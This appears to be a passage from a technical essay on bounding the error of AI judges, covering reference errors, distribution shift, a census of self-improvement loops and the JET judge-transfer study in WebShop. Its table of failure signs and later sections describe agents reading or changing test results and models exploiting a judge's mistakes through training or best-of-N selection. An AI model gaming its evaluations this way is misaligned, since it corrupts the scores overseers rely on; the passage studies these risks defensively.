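Suppose a judge disagrees with the reference on 4% of 1,000 probes after the developer has received 20 accept-or-reject answers from the suite. At 95% confidence, the sampling and leakage term is 0.092. Suppose also that the distance is at most 0.05 and at most 3% of the reference results are wrong.

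| Term | Value | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed disagreement | 0.04 | A better judge |
| Sampling and leakage | 0.092 | More probes or fewer answers |
| Distance | 0.05 | Probes closer to current outputs |
| Reference error | 0.03 | Better tests and corrected labels |
| Total | 0.21 | |

A judge that appears to be wrong 4% of the time could therefore be wrong up to 21% of the time. With 10,000 probes, sampling and leakage would fall to 0.029 and the total to 0.15. Even unlimited probes would leave a total of 0.12. Using the original 1,000 probes only once would bring the total to 0.16, close to the 0.15 from collecting 9,000 more.

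The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that all four problems add up. If the judge disagrees with the reference on 4% of outputs and the reference is wrong on 3%, the judge's real error rate is between 1% and 7%. It is 7% if the judge repeats every mistake in the reference, and 1% if every mistake in the reference causes a disagreement.

An overall error rate can also hide leniency. If 30% of current outputs are wrong, a judge with a 21% error rate could be accepting 70% of the wrong ones. A developer worried about this can apply the same three steps to the share of outputs that are both wrong and accepted.

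### Where the numbers come from

The tester can calculate the disagreement rate by counting, but needs an audit to estimate the reference error. If the tester checks 100 reference results and finds three wrong, the 95% upper limit on the reference error is nearly 8%, so this audit would not justify the 0.03 in the example. An audit that found 20 wrong in 1,000 would justify it.

The distance is harder to establish. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a similar bound for classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another. It defines the distance as twice the quantity used here, and states that one can't estimate it from a finite sample for arbitrary distributions. A developer may still know enough about where the outputs came from to put an upper limit on the distance. If 95% of an agent's current work comes from the same process that produced the probes and 5% comes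 from a new one, the distance is at most 0.05.

Other measures of distance are easier to estimate, but they don't remove the need for labels. The bound in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a New Divergence Measure* (2014) still has a term for any change in what counts as a correct label. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a bound that includes the error of the best single classifier for both kinds of data. Calculating that error requires labels from both.

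The simplest solution is to draw the probes at random from the current outputs, which makes the distance zero.

### Five conditions and the signs of failure

The bound is only useful if five conditions hold.

| Condition | Observation that shows it has failed |
|---|---|
| The reference is right often enough | An audit finds more wrong labels than the bound allows, or a known correct solution fails its tests |
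| The evidence is out of the judged model's reach | An agent passes a canary case, or a log shows it reading the tests or changing their results |
| The developer limits reuse | The judge does clearly better on the reused probes than on unused ones from the same source |
| The probes come from current outputs | A simple program can tell the probes from the current outputs |
| The developer fixed the gate in advance | A dated copy shows that the pass mark, the measure or the cases changed after the results came in |

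The program in the fourth row can also give a lower bound on the size of the failure. If it flags 30% of current outputs and 10% of the probes, the distance is at least 0.20, apart from sampling error, and the example's 0.05 is too low. If it flags both at similar rates, the distance may still be large, because a better program might distinguish them. The other signs can also miss a failure.

Two of the conditions have no term of their own in the bound. If the judged model can alter the reference results, the observed disagreement is meaningless, and adding a margin won't fix it. Choosing the gate afterwards causes a similar problem. If the developer can pick among five independent measures, and a useless new judge has a 5% chance of passing each one, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one.

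Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, base their view of trust on these two conditions. Their system, MetaRSI-v1, changes a model's training data, its weights and the software around it. They argue that nothing inside such a loop can distinguish a better model from an easier definition of success, because both raise the score. They conclude that a reported gain is a gain in capability if the evaluator, the tasks, the release rule and the spending records are all out of the system's reach. This goes too far, because the faulty contract label in Wahi's PROCTOR was out of the optimiser's reach and still made the agent worse.

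### When the model searches for the judge's mistakes

The bound covers an average over the model's current outputs, and training can shift those outputs towards ones the judge gets wrong. If the judge was wrong about 1% of the old outputs and the model now produces only outputs of the kind in that 1%, the distance between the old and new output distributions is at least 0.99. The inequality still holds, but its limit on the judge's error rate is then 100%, which gives the developer no information.

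Selection weakens the bound even if the model never changes. If a system makes N ordinary attempts and submits the one the judge prefers, the chance that the judge has misjudged the submitted attempt is at most N times its average error rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. With an error rate of up to 0.21, this bound exceeds 1 at five attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues accounted for the harm from wrong submissions, they found that the best number of attempts was often below 10.

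Running hidden tests on the outputs the search selects avoids this problem. So does a check like Freivalds' test, whose guarantee covers every possible answer.

### Work that nobody can run

Many kinds of work have no hidden tests. Tan and colleagues place 22 domains on a five-level scale according to how people check the work. They also count closed improvement loops, in which a system changes itself using evidence from its own runs, starts the next round from the changed version, and reports a result on a named benchmark.

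| Rung | How people check the work | Examples | Domains | Closed loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Executable tests or exact answers | Software, competition mathematics | 9 | 41 |
| 2 | Simulation or numerical convergence | Engineering design, simulated environments | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | Reproducing a reported result | Machine-learning replication, single-cell genomics | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Following a protocol with an instrument | Laboratory biology, robotics | 3 | 1 |
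| 5 | An expert's scoring guide, with no ground truth | Law, history, medicine | 6 | 1 |

Of the 55 loops, 53 are on the three most checkable rungs, and eight domains have none. The one loop in law classifies criminal charges, which Tan and colleagues regard as rung-1 work within a rung-5 field. They tested MetaRSI-v1 only on code and on science and mathematics questions with definite answers.

Tan and colleagues assigned the rungs themselves, based on the main benchmark for practical work in each domain. They included only systems that reported a number on a named benchmark, which may also exaggerate the pattern because such benchmarks are easier to build where a machine can check the answers.

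The pattern could also arise because models are better at checkable work. Tan and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations using the 17 domains with a capability score. The correlation between rung and number of loops was −0.67 after controlling for capability. The correlation between capability and number of loops was 0.45 after controlling for rung, which was not statistically significant. With only 17 domains, this is weak evidence that capability doesn't matter. The scores are also a poor guide to practical skill, because several come from multiple-choice tests taken by GPT-4o, an old model. Even if rung explains the pattern, the census shows only where researchers have built loops, not that a loop in law or history would fail.

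### JET: moving a judge to new tasks

One way to judge tasks that lack reference results is to develop the judge on similar tasks that have them. *JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) uses this approach in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to buy a product that matches a request. The reward runs from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the requirements.

The judge is a program that extracts facts from the record of a shopping session, uses a language model to assess them and adjusts the resulting score. Over 20 rounds, another model rewrote this program to predict the known rewards on 500 clothing tasks. The researchers chose the version that performed best on 300 more and froze it. The frozen judge then guided 40 rounds of rewriting the shopping agent's program on 500 tasks involving garden, beauty, electronics and grocery products. The true rewards for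 those tasks stayed hidden until those rounds ended.

The table gives averages over five searches. The fixed judge used a scoring guide that nobody had tuned on labelled tasks. "New tasks" are another 500 non-clothing tasks that were not used in the search.

| Starting program | Guidance | Reward, search tasks | Reward, new tasks | New tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | The rewriting model's own scores | 0.614 | 0.626 | 24.8% |
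| Untuned | Fixed judge | 0.697 | 0.701 | 37.2% |
| Untuned | Transferred judge | 0.780 | 0.792 | 50.6% |
| Tuned on clothing | No search | 0.626 | 0.639 | 27.6% |
| Tuned on clothing | Fixed judge | 0.659 | 0.670 | 32.6% |
| Tuned on clothing | Transferred judge | 0.695 | 0.695 | 34.2% |

The size of the advantage is uncertain. In a separate series with the same tasks and search settings, an untuned program guided by an evolved judge scored only 0.698 on the search tasks, about the same as the fixed judge in the main experiment.

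The transferred judge also became less accurate on the new kinds of product. Its average error in predicting the reward was 0.117 on unused clothing tasks, but on the new products it was 0.168 for programs that the fixed judge had guided and 0.184 for programs that the transferred judge had guided itself. The fixed judge's error was higher, about 0.22, but was nearly the same for both groups. The search may have found some of the transferred judge's weaknesses, though the difference between 0.168 and 0.184 is small.

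Even so, in all five searches from the untuned program, the transferred judge picked the best program the search produced. It was much worse at recognising complete failures. In a separate comparison, it gave an average score of 0.40 to 15 sessions that earned nothing, while the fixed judge gave them 0.15. A developer could reasonably use this judge to rank shopping programs, but not to approve individual purchases.

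### What licenses the transfer

The same scoring rule applied to clothing and everything else, and the session records contained the information needed to apply it. Much of what the judge learned was ordinary code that approximated this rule. The judge predicted rewards slightly better with the language model switched off.

A second experiment shows the ideal case. The task was to push a T-shaped block into a goal area, and the reward was the share of that area the block covered. The judge worked out this formula from the visible positions, so it had no error when Teng and colleagues changed the starting positions and the physics.

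*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* says that error bounds depend on several assumptions, including that the same input has the same chance of each label in both settings. This assumption can't be checked with unlabeled records. If the shop started requiring approval for orders over $100, a purchase that used to be correct could become wrong, although the session record and the judge's score would stay the same. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test changes to the reward rule or outcomes that depend on unseen information. JET therefore provides no evidence that a judge developed on software could assess legal advice.

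### What human labels can and cannot replace

People can supply the reference results when there is nothing to run. They can also check a transfer like JET's by labelling a random sample of the new outputs. They should do this before seeing the judge's verdicts, so that its mistakes don't influence their labels.

Human labels have an error rate, which the tester can estimate by having two people label the same outputs independently. If each person is wrong with probability e on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 10% therefore implies that each is wrong about 5.3% of the time. If they share a misunderstanding, the true error rate is higher, and the tester cannot detect this from how often they agree.

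A fairly small set of fresh labels can be as useful as a large suite that the developer has used many times. Suppose people label 300 outputs drawn at random from the model's current work, the developer uses the labels once, and the judge disagrees with 10% of them. The sampling term is 0.071 and the distance is zero, so the bound is

0.10 + 0.071 + 0 + 0.053 = 0.22.

This is almost the same as the 0.21 from 1,000 executed probes and 20 answers, even though the observed disagreement is more than twice as high.

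Human labels can't replace an inspection of a system's state, because a false transcript can mislead people as easily as it misleads a judge. On the fifth rung, there may be no single right answer for the labels to match. Two competent lawyers can disagree about a contract clause without either making a mistake. In such cases, a judge's error rate measures how often it disagrees with a particular panel, so the developer has to decide whose standard the judge should follow.
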